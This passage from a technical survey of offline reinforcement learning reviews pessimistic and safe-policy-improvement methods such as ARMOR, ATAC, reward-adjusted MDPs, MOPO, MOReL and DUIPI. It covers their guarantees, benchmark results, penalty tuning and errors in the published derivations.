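ATAC's guarantee covers only the policy that collected the data. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend relative pessimism to any reference policy. Their method, ARMOR, which Xie and colleagues had introduced in a shorter paper, solves

max_π min_{P ∈ U_α} [ J(π, P) − J(π_B, P) ]

This is the objective of Petrik and colleagues with a different uncertainty set. U_α contains every model in a chosen class whose fit to the logged data is within α of the best. The measure of fit combines the log-likelihood of the observed transitions with the squared error in the rewards.

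For a finite MDP with known rewards and no other restriction on the transition probabilities, the condition becomes

Σ_{s,a} N(s,a) · KL( P̂(·|s,a), P(·|s,a) ) ≤ α

where KL(P̂, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ P̂ log(P̂/P). Nature has a single allowance for the whole model, and changes at frequently observed pairs use up more of it. The set is therefore not rectangular, and it cannot make every estimate as wrong as possible at once. It also allows transitions that the log does not contain, unlike the Kullback–Leibler sets discussed earlier, which take the divergence in the other direction.

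The earlier safety proof still applies if U_α contains the true model and the class of policies contains the reference policy. For a finite class of N models, an α proportional to log(N/δ) is enough, regardless of the amount of logged data. Any larger α is also safe, so an organisation that is unsure can choose a high value.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The log contains only moves to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. A method that relies on the log alone goes left. ARMOR's candidate models include one in which the reference policy is rewarded for going right. To do at least as well as the reference policy in that model, ARMOR must go right too.

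With a suitable α, the return also comes close to that of any policy π† the data cover. The shortfall is at most proportional to

( √C(π†) + √C(π_B) ) · V_max/(1−γ) · √( log(m/δ)/n )

where m is the number of models, n is the number of transitions and C(π) measures how much larger a model's error can be in the situations that π visits than in the log. For the policy that collected the data, C is 1. Like the bound of Petrik and colleagues, this one has a term for the comparison policy and a term for the baseline.

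No such method can guarantee an improvement over a reference policy that is optimal in some plausible model P₀. No other policy can beat the reference in P₀, so the guaranteed improvement is zero, and keeping the reference is a valid solution. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that ARMOR cannot improve on its own output, or on the best policy for any single model in the set. An organisation that already uses the nominal optimum therefore cannot obtain a guaranteed improvement from the same data.

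### Benchmark results

Both methods were tested on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for simulated robots, where a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table shows the reported scores averaged over groups of datasets. In these tests, ARMOR's reference policy was an imitation of the data-collecting policy.

| Datasets | Policy that collected the data | Simple imitation | ATAC | ARMOR |
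|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 46 | 32 | 88 | 88 |
| Robot hand, human demonstrations (4) | 87 | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| Robot hand, demonstrations and imitations (4) | 39 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Robot hand, expert policy (4) | 101 | 87 | 115 | 106 |

On the walking and running tasks, both methods nearly double the score of the policy that collected the data. On all eight datasets of human demonstrations or imitations of them, both score lower than the policy that collected the data. Simple imitation also fails on most of these tasks, which suggests the networks could not reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour from the available data. The guarantee assumes the policy class contains the baseline, and its slack is small only with enough data.

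Cheng and colleagues also tested a version of ATAC with absolute pessimism. On one dataset that mixes medium and expert data, it scored 47 and ATAC scored 112, but it did better than ATAC on a few others. They chose β for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the simulator. An organisation that cannot experiment safely would have to choose β without such tests.

A separate test of ARMOR is closer to the setting of safe policy improvement. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 14 datasets of medium or poor quality and a near-expert reference policy, which often took actions missing from the data. The learned policy was the reference plus a correction. It was no worse than the reference on any of the 14 datasets and was clearly better on 5.

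"No worse" means only that the confidence intervals overlapped, a criterion that is easy to meet when an interval is wide or the correction is close to zero. Still, the reference was better than what ARMOR learned from the data alone on 12 of the 14 datasets, so keeping its performance was an achievement.

### How the guarantees fit with NP-hardness

None of these methods solves the general problem in polynomial time. The heuristic exactly solves a different problem, in which the baseline's transitions are known.

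ATAC also simplifies the comparison with the baseline by taking the baseline's states and actions directly from the log, so the adversary's choices affect one value function instead of two.

In a finite MDP, the critic can be a table with one number for each state-action pair. L is then linear in these numbers and E is convex and quadratic in them, so standard methods can find the worst critic in polynomial time. Each policy update multiplies each action's probability by a simple factor, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

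This is consistent with the hardness result because ATAC solves an easier problem. Its critic only has to fit the data on average and need not be the value function of any possible model. The adversary is therefore less constrained than nature, and the guaranteed improvement can be smaller than the true optimum. ATAC also requires data collected by the baseline, and its safety guarantee holds only up to a slack.

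The hardness result applies to ARMOR because it keeps the original objective, allows any reference policy, and can use as its model class one of the rectangular sets for which evaluating baseline regret is NP-hard. Its theorems apply to an exact solution, but the implementation takes gradient steps on a relaxed version of the game and is not guaranteed to find the worst model. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the safety property fails if the adversary is far from solving its minimisation.

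If the search for the worst model stops too early, it finds a model that is too favourable to the new policy, so the computed improvement is too high. An organisation could then deploy an unsafe policy. Value iteration for a robust MDP avoids this problem if it starts from the lowest possible values.

### Later variations

*Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses ATAC's game with policies that are solutions of optimisation problems. The method is robust to overestimated values only near the best policy parameters, but relative pessimism extends this robustness to a larger region.

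Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, study whether the reference should stay fixed. Their method divides one large policy change into several smaller ones. The first policy stays close to the logged actions, and each later policy stays close to the one before it. The method has no adversary, so it is not a form of relative pessimism.

The experiments covered nine walking and running datasets with a range of limits on the total change. For moderately large limits, four steps gave an average score of 80, compared with 42 for a single step. For the largest limits, the scores were 41 for four steps and 19 for one. With small limits, the number of steps made little difference.

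The moving reference may not explain the gain. In a control experiment that kept the later policies close to the first policy instead of the preceding one, the average score was 0.7 points higher, although some tasks scored lower. The safety guarantee is also weaker than ATAC's. Choi and colleagues give a lower bound on the improvement, but it subtracts twice the critic's largest error on the policies involved, and the method does nothing to keep that error small.

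## Lowering rewards where data are scarce

ATAC's critic lowers an action's estimated value more when the log contains less data on it, but finding the worst critic means solving a game. A simpler method fixes the penalty in advance. Petrik and colleagues keep the nominal model's transition probabilities and subtract from each reward an amount that grows with the error bound:

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) − γR_max/(1−γ) · e(s,a)

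This is the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP). It is an ordinary MDP, so standard dynamic programming solves it without an inner minimisation. Let the adjusted return J̃(π) be the return of π in this MDP.

### Why the adjusted return is a lower bound

The method rests on an ordering that holds for every policy if U contains the true model:

J̃(π) ≤ min_{P ∈ U} J(π, P) ≤ J(π, P*)

The second inequality holds because P* is in U. To prove the first, take any model P in U and let V be the value function of π under P.

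1. At a single pair (s,a), replacing P with P̂ changes the expected next value by Σ_s′ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) V(s′). No value exceeds R_max/(1−γ) in size and the L1 distance is at most e(s,a), so the change is at most e(s,a)R_max/(1−γ). Discounting it by one step gives exactly the amount subtracted from the reward.
2. Now consider a process that follows P̂ for its first k transitions and P from then on. Letting it follow P̂ for one more transition changes the return by at most γ^k times the expected penalty at step k.
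3. As k grows from zero without limit, the process changes from P to P̂. Adding up the changes shows that J(π, P̂) − J(π, P) is at most the expected discounted sum of penalties in the nominal model.
4. That sum is also the difference between J(π, P̂) and J̃(π), because the adjustment subtracts these penalties and changes nothing else. Therefore J̃(π) ≤ J(π, P).

The argument works for every P in U, including the worst one.

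Petrik and colleagues then apply the acceptance test, using the policy's adjusted return in place of its worst-case return. The ordering makes the result safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It also means that the reward-adjusted MDP can find an improvement only when the robust MDP finds one too.

In return, lowering rewards is faster than solving a robust MDP, but that advantage has shrunk since 2016. On the three control problems timed earlier, robust updates with the homotopy method took only two to five times as long as ordinary ones.

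### Where the slack comes from

The proof uses the largest value that any state could have to bound the damage from an error. In an L1 ball, nature can move a probability of at most e(s,a)/2 from the best next state to the worst, so the penalty is exact only if one of these states is worth R_max/(1−γ) and the other −R_max/(1−γ). Petrik and colleagues say this is why the method can be overly conservative.

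In the example of the two-state machine (nominal return 5.5, γ = 0.9, L1 radius 0.4), a working machine is worth only 1 more than a broken one, because the probabilities of working or being broken the next day are the same from both states.

| Assumed range of next-state values | Penalty per step | Adjusted return |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10, as in the reward-adjusted MDP | 3.6 | −30.5 |
| 0 to 10, since no reward is negative | 1.8 | −12.5 |
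| the actual difference of 1 | 0.18 | 3.7 |

The last row equals the exact worst-case return. The first row is below −10, the lowest return that any MDP with rewards between −1 and 1 could produce, because the method subtracts a penalty for a total loss at every step, even though a total loss can happen only once.

Adjusted values this low also cause an error in a second result. Petrik and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall from the best policy with the same formula as for the robust MDP, but their proof assumes that no adjusted value exceeds R_max/(1−γ) in magnitude. Suppose that γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and the first step of a policy has an error bound of 0.01. In the real environment, this step almost always leads to a fully known state worth 20. In the nominal model, it leads with probability 0.005 to an unexplored state worth −20, which has an error bound of 2 and which the process never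 leaves. The adjusted return is then about 4.0 below the true return, while the printed proof allows a difference of only 0.38. The formula becomes valid if the best policy's error is averaged over its visits in the nominal model instead of the real environment. The safety result does not depend on this part of the proof.

### Theoretical and tuned penalties

Since e(s,a) is proportional to 1/√N(s,a), the penalty has the form κ/√N(s,a). For 25 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the error bound e(s,a) is 7.06/√N(s,a) and the penalty is 19 times this bound, so κ is about 134.

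In the grid of Laroche and colleagues, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so no return exceeds 1. Using this limit instead of R_max/(1−γ) = 20 reduces κ to 6.7. Also accounting for the fact that returns cannot be negative reduces κ to about 3.4.

Laroche and colleagues also estimated the rewards, which removes the factor γ, and set δ to 0.1. They give the theoretical penalty as 100/√N(s,a), although their formula gives about 141/√N(s,a). They then treated κ as a free parameter and tried values from 0.0001 to 100. The value that worked in the grid was 0.003.

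| Choice of κ | Penalty per step at 100 visits | Total penalty over 20 discounted steps |
|---|---|---|
| 134, from theory | 13.4 | 268 |
| 6.7, if returns are at most 1 | 0.67 | 13.4 |
| 0.003, tuned | 0.0003 | 0.006 |

The best policy's return in the grid is 0.6, so a theoretical penalty of either 134 or 6.7 far outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. The tuned penalty is about 45,000 times smaller than the first and 2,200 times smaller than the second.

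Only a narrow range of κ was useful. Laroche and colleagues report that the policy avoided the goal when κ was 0.004 or more, and that the penalty had almost no effect when κ was 0.002 or less. The first result is hard to reconcile with their formula. Every observed state-action pair has at least one visit, so with κ = 0.004 the penalties can add up to at most 0.08. The baseline's logged actions reach the goal and return about 0.4, so avoiding the goal could not be optimal. The experiments probably applied a penalty at least five times as large as the formula implies, but even one 100 times as large would be far below the theoretical penalty.

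A value of κ tuned on one problem may also fail on another. In the one-decision example with 200 episodes, a rare action that succeeded in both of its trials has an estimated return of 1, so it wrongly looks better than the usual action, whose estimate is 0.6. The penalty corrects this mistake only if κ exceeds 0.63, so 0.003 would be too small. Any larger κ also works here, because the best action is also the one with the most data. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, κ must be ten times as large to have the same effect.

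### What guarantee survives tuning

The proof that the adjusted return is a lower bound requires penalties large enough to cover the actual errors. If returns are at most 1, a κ of 0.003 corresponds to an error bound of 0.0032/√N(s,a). In the middle of the grid, the typical L1 error is about 1/√N(s,a), roughly 300 times larger, so the implied uncertainty set will almost never contain the true model.

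The tuned value also does not correspond to a meaningful confidence level, even a weak one. Setting δ to 1, which guarantees nothing, only lowers κ from 6.7 to 6.3. This derivation gives no guarantee for smaller κ.

An organisation can still recover the full guarantee by using the tuned penalty only to propose a policy, which must then pass the robust MDP's acceptance test with the original error bounds. The bound holds for all policies at once, so the organisation can try many values of κ on the same log. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, however, the safety test failed every time. They reported the results without it, so those results carry no guarantee.

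They also picked κ by measuring how the resulting policies performed in the true environment, over 100,000 simulated logs. An organisation with a single log and no simulator can't do this. It could set aside part of the log to test candidates, as in the method of Thomas and colleagues, but it would have to account for the number of candidates tested.

### Giving rarely seen pairs the lowest value

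R-MIN is the limiting case of a penalty. It subtracts nothing at pairs with more than N_∧ visits and reduces all others to the lowest possible value, R_min/(1−γ), where R_min is the smallest possible reward. It therefore avoids the absurdly low returns in the machine example. Scholl and colleagues stress that the replacement must be made in every round of policy evaluation, not only at the end. Otherwise, pairs that lead to rarely visited ones would keep their inflated values.

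A drawback of the sharp threshold is that R-MIN treats an estimate as exact at N_∧ + 1 visits. Suppose the one-decision example has 300 episodes, with three visits to each rare action, and N_∧ is 2. Two successes in three trials are enough to make a rare action look better than the usual one, and this happens for at least one of the ten rare actions in 91% of logs. A penalty of κ/√N(s,a) would reject all of these actions with κ = 1.7, which is roughly the value a standard confidence bound gives for eleven actions and δ = 0.05. The theoretical penalty is thus usable when there is only one decision, but becomes excessive when penalties accumulate over many steps.

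In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to large state spaces, where counting visits is impractical. They estimate how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and give a value of 0 to pairs whose estimated frequency is below a threshold. Returns cannot be negative in their setting, so 0 is the lowest possible value. They aim to come close to the best policy among those that rarely leave the well-observed region.

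They also report a case in which this works better than baseline bootstrapping. When the exact baseline is unknown, bootstrapping has to copy an estimate of it, and that estimate is also unreliable at rarely seen state-action pairs. On a small constructed problem, bootstrapping found the best policy less often as the log grew and rare events began to appear in it, and it recovered only with much more data. But Simão and colleagues found that an estimated baseline worked almost as well as the true one, so the risk of using an estimate probably depends on how much a few rare states matter.

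### Penalties from learned models

Two methods apply these ideas to problems with continuous states, using a neural network to predict the next state. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) follows the pattern of the reward-adjusted MDP, and *MOReL* (2020) follows that of R-MIN.

MOPO trains a policy in the learned model with the reward R(s,a) − λu(s,a), where u(s,a) is an upper bound on the model's error. The theory allows several measures of error. If u bounds the L1 distance and the values are known only to be at most R_max/(1−γ) in size, then λ = γR_max/(1−γ) and the penalty is identical to that of Petrik and colleagues. If similar states are assumed to have similar values, u can instead bound the distance between the predicted and true next states. This can give a much smaller penalty, but Yu and colleagues note that the assumption generally can't be verified.

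MOPO has no acceptance test, so its guarantee takes a different form. Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the path of π in the learned model. For every policy π, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

J(π̂, P*) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π, P*) − 2λε(π)

The first step is the lower bound proved above, and the second holds because π̂ has the highest adjusted return. The last step holds because the penalty subtracts λε(π) from the return of π, and model errors subtract at most the same amount again. Taking π to be the baseline π_B shows that the return of π̂ is at most 2λε(π_B) below the baseline's. This bound is small if the baseline generated the data and the model is accurate for the states and actions the baseline visits. The same argument gives the reward-adjusted MDP a guarantee without its acceptance test, provided that κ keeps its theoretical value.

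The implementation departs from this theory. Yu and colleagues train several networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and use the largest predicted standard deviation as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave the choice of λ to the user. Because u also includes randomness in the environment, it can behave differently from e(s,a). For an action with a random outcome, e(s,a) shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but u does not.

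*MOReL* uses an all-or-nothing penalty instead of a graded one. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the process never leaves and where it receives a large negative reward. In practice, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a pair counts as unknown if the predictions of several learned models differ by more than a threshold.

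Suppose that the error bound is at most ε at every known pair and that HALT is worth −R_max/(1−γ). The chosen policy's return can then fall below that of any policy π by at most

2γR_max/(1−γ)² · ε + 2R_max/(1−γ) · E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before π first takes an unknown pair in the real environment. If every pair is known, the last term vanishes and the formula becomes the earlier guarantee for the nominal optimum. Otherwise, the cost depends on how soon π gets into unknown territory. With γ = 0.95, a baseline that takes an unknown pair after 50 steps adds 3.1 R_max to the limit, and one that does so after 100 steps adds 0.24 R_max. The same reasoning applies to R-MIN, with the visit threshold deciding which pairs are known.

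Yu and colleagues argue that a graded penalty has an advantage over this switch because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Their experiments are stronger evidence that the penalty improves performance than that it makes the policy safe. MOPO scored higher than the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets, and higher than simple imitation of the data on 10. But on the dataset that mixes medium and expert data for the one-legged hopping robot, it scored 24 while imitation scored 112.

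The penalty was most useful when the task differed from the one in the data. In one test, the logged data came from a simulated animal running, and the new reward was for jumping while running. The best logged episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it. A method that stays close to the logged actions could hardly score so far above the best logged episode.

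*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that such penalties were good at detecting where the learned model was wrong, but less good at detecting how far a state-action pair was from the data. The two can differ because a network sometimes predicts correctly far from its training data. This is a reason to penalise estimated error instead of distance from the data, but it also means that a state-action pair with a small penalty may still be poorly covered by the data.

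### Penalising the update instead of the model

Like the uncertainty sets of Petrik and Russell, a penalty needs to cover only the effect of the errors on the one value function that an update uses. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, build pessimistic value iteration on this observation. They study episodes of fixed length. With discounting, the update is

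V̂(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) − Γ(s,a) ]

where Γ(s,a) must be at least as large as the error that P̂ causes in the discounted expected value of V̂. The method also prevents any value from falling below the lowest possible one.

With such a Γ, the bracket never overstates what the action is worth in the real environment when V̂ describes the future, so V̂ is a lower bound on the chosen policy's true value. The bracket also understates that worth by at most 2Γ(s,a), once for the penalty and once for the error. Following another policy π step by step therefore gives

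J(π, P*) − J(π̂, P*) ≤ 2 · (expected discounted sum of Γ along the path of π in the real environment)

As in MOPO's guarantee, only the data along the path of π matter. But here that is the path π follows in the real environment, so a mistaken prediction that π will enter an unexplored region no longer loosens the bound.

The policy that is optimal in the estimated model tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated. Subtracting the penalty Γ removes this bias, and the remaining loss depends only on uncertainty about the states and actions that the best policy visits. For linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can reduce this loss by more than a factor that depends on the dimension and the episode length.

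In the 25-state grid, κ would be about 1.9 instead of 3.4, with returns between 0 and 1 and a value function fixed in advance. As with the robust MDP, this smaller value is not valid if V̂ comes from the same log as P̂.

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues solve the problem by splitting the log and using a fresh part for each update. Their method, VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds), subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N(s,a) during value iteration. When there is only one decision to make, it chooses the action whose reward has the highest lower bound. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups MOPO with VI-LCB, and MOReL with methods that cut off unknown state-action pairs.

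Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by C*. For each state-action pair, they divide how often the best policy visits it by how often it occurs in the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. In the one-decision example, the usual action is the best one and makes up 90% of the log, so C* is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the best action were instead a rare one that makes up 1% of the log, C* would be 100. With N observations, the shortfall of the lower-confidence-bound method is at most proportional to √(C*/N), so the log would have to be about 90 times as long to give the same limit if the rare action were best.

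When C* is close to 1, the data come almost entirely from the best policy, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. The method achieves this without knowing C*. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that its rate is essentially the best possible for single decisions that depend on an observed context, if there are at least two contexts, and show that it is nearly the best possible for full MDPs. They also construct problems in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward falls short by a fixed amount, however long the log is.

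### Why pessimism is not always better

These results assume that the log covers the best policy to some degree. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They study a single choice among several actions, where the number of observations of each action is fixed and any action may be the best. They compare pessimistic rules, which choose the action with the highest estimated reward minus a multiple of its uncertainty, with optimistic rules, which add the multiple instead, and neutral rules, which use the estimate alone. They prove that all three kinds are minimax optimal, which means that, up to a constant factor, no rule has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

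A two-action example shows why. One action has a known value. The other has been tried 100 times, and the standard deviation of a single reward is 1, so the standard error of its mean reward is 0.1. The pessimistic rule subtracts one standard error from that mean, and the optimistic rule adds one.

| True value of the uncertain action | Expected loss, pessimistic | Expected loss, neutral | Expected loss, optimistic |
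|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 above the known one | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| 0.11 below the known one | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.051 |

Pessimism loses more than optimism when the uncertain action is better, and less when it is worse. The two have the same worst-case loss, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The neutral rule has the smallest worst-case loss, about 0.017.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can do well in every environment. If a rule is optimal in one, there is another where its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than necessary. To justify pessimism, they propose a criterion that weights the loss by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. Under this criterion, a rule has to do especially well when the log contains plenty of data on the best action, as pessimistic rules do.

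In safe policy improvement, deploying a policy worse than the baseline is more serious than missing an improvement. If the baseline always takes the known action, the pessimistic rule misses an improvement in the first row of the table but remains safe, while the optimistic rule often deploys a policy worse than the baseline in the second row. The safety condition therefore justifies pessimism even without a general minimax advantage.

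The argument reverses if the baseline takes the uncertain action. In the first row, the pessimistic rule then switches away from a good baseline nearly half the time. The robust MDP made the same mistake when it chose a certain 1 over a likely 2.

### Penalty methods in 2025 and 2026

Penalties remain a standard tool. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives R(s,a) − λu(s,a) as the generic reward for methods that learn a model from a fixed dataset. There, u is typically the disagreement between several models, which measures uncertainty from limited data, not randomness in the environment. This disagreement is closer to e(s,a) than the standard deviation used in the original MOPO is.

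Newer methods also use MOReL's switch. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of learned model and ends a simulated path when it enters an unreliable region. The paper shows that this is equivalent to planning in an MDP like MOReL's, except that the final state has a reward of zero. Zero is pessimistic only when continuing would earn a positive return, so if rewards can be negative, a policy could score better by ending the path early.

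The size of the penalty, λ, still has to be chosen by trial and error. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, with a penalty like MOPO's. When λ was 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the learned model by exploiting the model's errors. When λ was 2 or more, the policy stayed where the model's uncertainty was low and became too cautious. A value of 1 worked well, and the useful range lay within about a factor of two on either side, as in the grid of Laroche and colleagues.

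*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) repeats the complaint that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the dataset contains the expert's own behaviour. Too large a penalty may also explain this failure. With well-calibrated error estimates and the right λ, MOPO should match the expert, because data are plentiful along the expert's path. The learned model's reward cannot be used to find the right λ, because in the robot experiment it was highest when the policy was exploiting the model's errors.

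## Carrying estimation error through the Bellman updates

A penalty subtracted from each reward adds up along a path as if every estimate were wrong in the same direction, but independent errors partly cancel. If a policy collects 100 rewards and the estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of 1, whereas adding the standard deviations would give 10. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar chain of H steps to show that adding standard deviations can overstate the uncertainty by a factor of √H. The variances of independent errors add up, so dynamic programming can compute the total variance alongside the values.

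In 2008, Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz, in *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning*, built a method for fixed datasets on this idea. It estimates the variance of every transition probability and reward, carries these variances through each Bellman update, and chooses actions by

Q(s,a) − ξ √Var Q(s,a)

where ξ sets the degree of caution. With ξ = 0, the method optimises the nominal model.

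### Variances of the estimates

For observed frequencies, the estimated variance of a transition probability is

Var P̂(s′|s,a) = P̂(s′|s,a) (1 − P̂(s′|s,a)) / (N(s,a) − 1)

This formula fails when data are scarcest. Hans and Udluft (2009) point out in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* that if an action has been tried twice and led to the same state both times, the variance is zero. They prefer a Dirichlet prior, which adds α imaginary visits to every possible next state before counting the real ones. The denominator then becomes N(s,a) + α|S| + 1, and P̂ includes the imaginary visits.

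The choice of α can change the estimated probabilities considerably. Suppose an action in the 25-state grid has been tried ten times and led to the same state every time. With α = 1, the estimated probability of that state is only 11/35, or 31%. Hans and Udluft recommend α = m/|S|, where m is the average number of next states that an action can lead to. With m = 4, the estimate is 73%.

These variances depend on the outcomes of the visits as well as their number, unlike a count penalty. *EUBRL* (2025) proves that their sum over next states shrinks at least as fast as 1/N and at most as fast as 1/N². The faster rate applies if every visit has the same outcome. An action with a predictable result therefore has less uncertainty left than a noisy one after the same number of visits.

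### The variance update

First-order error propagation, a standard tool for measurements, approximates a function by a straight line near the estimates. If the inputs x_i have uncorrelated errors, then

Var f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)² Var x_i

The function here is the Bellman update, with a reward that may depend on the next state:

Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) [ R̂(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

Its derivative is γP̂(s′|s,a) with respect to V(s′), R̂(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) with respect to the transition probability, and P̂(s′|s,a) with respect to the reward. Squaring each derivative and multiplying by the corresponding variance gives

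Var Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ γ² P̂(s′|s,a)² Var V(s′)

+ Σ_s′ [ R̂(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]² Var P̂(s′|s,a)

+ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a)² Var R̂(s,a,s′)

For a policy π, V(s′) is an average of action values, so the same rule gives Var V(s′) = Σ_a′ π(a′|s′)² Var Q(s′,a′). If the policy stays fixed, repeatedly updating Q and Var Q together makes both converge.

This is the update in the 2009 paper and in the chapter by Schneegass, Hans and Udluft, *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Scholl and colleagues' version omits the squares on the derivatives for transition probabilities and rewards, and wrongly squares π inside the derivative for transition probabilities. Under that printed formula, a next state worth −10 would lower the variance and could make it negative. The 2010 chapter also contains a slip, since its formula for Var V squares π but its pseudocode does not. Neither misprint shows that the programs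 used in the experiments had the same error.

### Full covariance and diagonal form

The formula above ignores correlations between errors. The original method keeps them in a covariance matrix C of all action values, transition probabilities and rewards. Each update replaces C with D C Dᵀ, where D is the matrix of derivatives of the update. In the limit, each local error affects an action value in proportion to the discounted number of times the policy visits the state-action pair where the error arises.

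Schneegass and colleagues report that computation for the covariance update grows as (|S||A|)^2.376, compared with |S|²|A| for an ordinary update, and say that this can rule out problems with more than a few hundred states. Hans and Udluft therefore kept only the variances, which form the diagonal of the covariance matrix. They called the resulting method DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration). Its computation grows at the same rate as ordinary dynamic programming.

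They timed both versions on Wet-Chicken, a problem in which a canoeist earns more the closer the canoe is to a waterfall but has to start again after going over it.

| River size | States | Full covariance | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 5.61 s | 0.002 s |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | about 1,100 s | 0.034 s |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | not feasible | 1.61 s |

Hans and Udluft justify dropping the correlations by arguing that different state-action pairs usually have little chance of reaching the same next state. But the diagonal form also drops the correlations between the transition probabilities of a single pair, which are never negligible because those probabilities must sum to 1.

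### Two next states worth the same

Suppose an action leads to one of two states, each worth 10 after discounting. Each has an estimated probability of 0.5 with a variance of 0.01. The diagonal form gives a variance of 10² × 0.01 + 10² × 0.01 = 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.4. The true uncertainty is zero, because if one probability is too high, the other is too low by the same amount, and the action is worth 10 either way.

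| Values of the two next states | Standard deviation, diagonal form | Correct standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 and 10 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 10 and −10 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

The error can be positive or negative. It also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, as the second and third rows show. Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing problem doesn't change the best policy in an ordinary MDP, but it can change the policy that DUIPI selects.

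The full covariance matrix avoids this mistake. Replacing the transition term in the diagonal form with the variance of R̂ + γV across next states under P̂, divided by N(s,a) − 1, also avoids it. The new term takes no longer to compute and is zero when both possible next states are equally good. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a penalty based on the same quantity, the variance of the next value divided by the visit count.

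Correlations between the values of different states are harder to restore. If an action leads to x or y with equal probability, and both lead to the same uncertain state, then their values share the same error. The diagonal form treats the two errors as independent, which halves the estimated variance of the action's value.

The diagonal form is less accurate for loops. If a process always returns to the same state and the estimated reward there has a standard deviation of σ, the same error recurs at every step. With γ = 0.95, the value has a standard deviation of σ/(1−γ) = 20σ, but the diagonal form gives σ/√(1−γ²) ≈ 3.2σ.

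This probably explains much of DUIPI's failure on RiverSwim, where an attempt to swim right most often leaves the swimmer in place. The 2010 chapter used negative values of ξ there, which encourage exploration by rewarding uncertainty. Over 5,000 steps, full covariance earned 2.59 million and DUIPI earned 0.62 million. Schneegass and colleagues attribute DUIPI's result to the neglected correlations, which made it underestimate the uncertainty and stay with a small reward nearby. On an 18-state maze with weaker correlations, DUIPI did slightly better than full covariance.

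### Why the policy may randomise

Schneegass and colleagues call a policy "certain-optimal" if it maximises the performance it will exceed with a given probability. They change the policy during the iteration, so that Q and Var Q always describe the policy under construction. Computing the nominal optimum and its variances first, then switching to the action with the highest Q − ξ√Var Q in each state, would be inconsistent, because both Q and its variance assume that the old policy takes over after one step.

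A deterministic version of this iteration may never converge. Suppose two actions in a state look equally good. The policy repeats its current action on later visits to the state, so that action's estimation error accumulates, while the other action's error counts only once. The other action then looks more certain and the policy switches to it, which reverses the comparison. DUIPI ignores the correlations that cause this cycle, but it can oscillate for another reason. A safer action may look almost as good as a riskier one when the policy would take it only one time, but clearly worse when the policy takes it on every visit.

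Their solution starts from equal probabilities and, at iteration t, raises the probability of the action with the highest Q − ξ√Var Q by up to 1/t. The steps shrink, so the policy can settle on a mixture of actions, but their sum is infinite, so any policy remains reachable.

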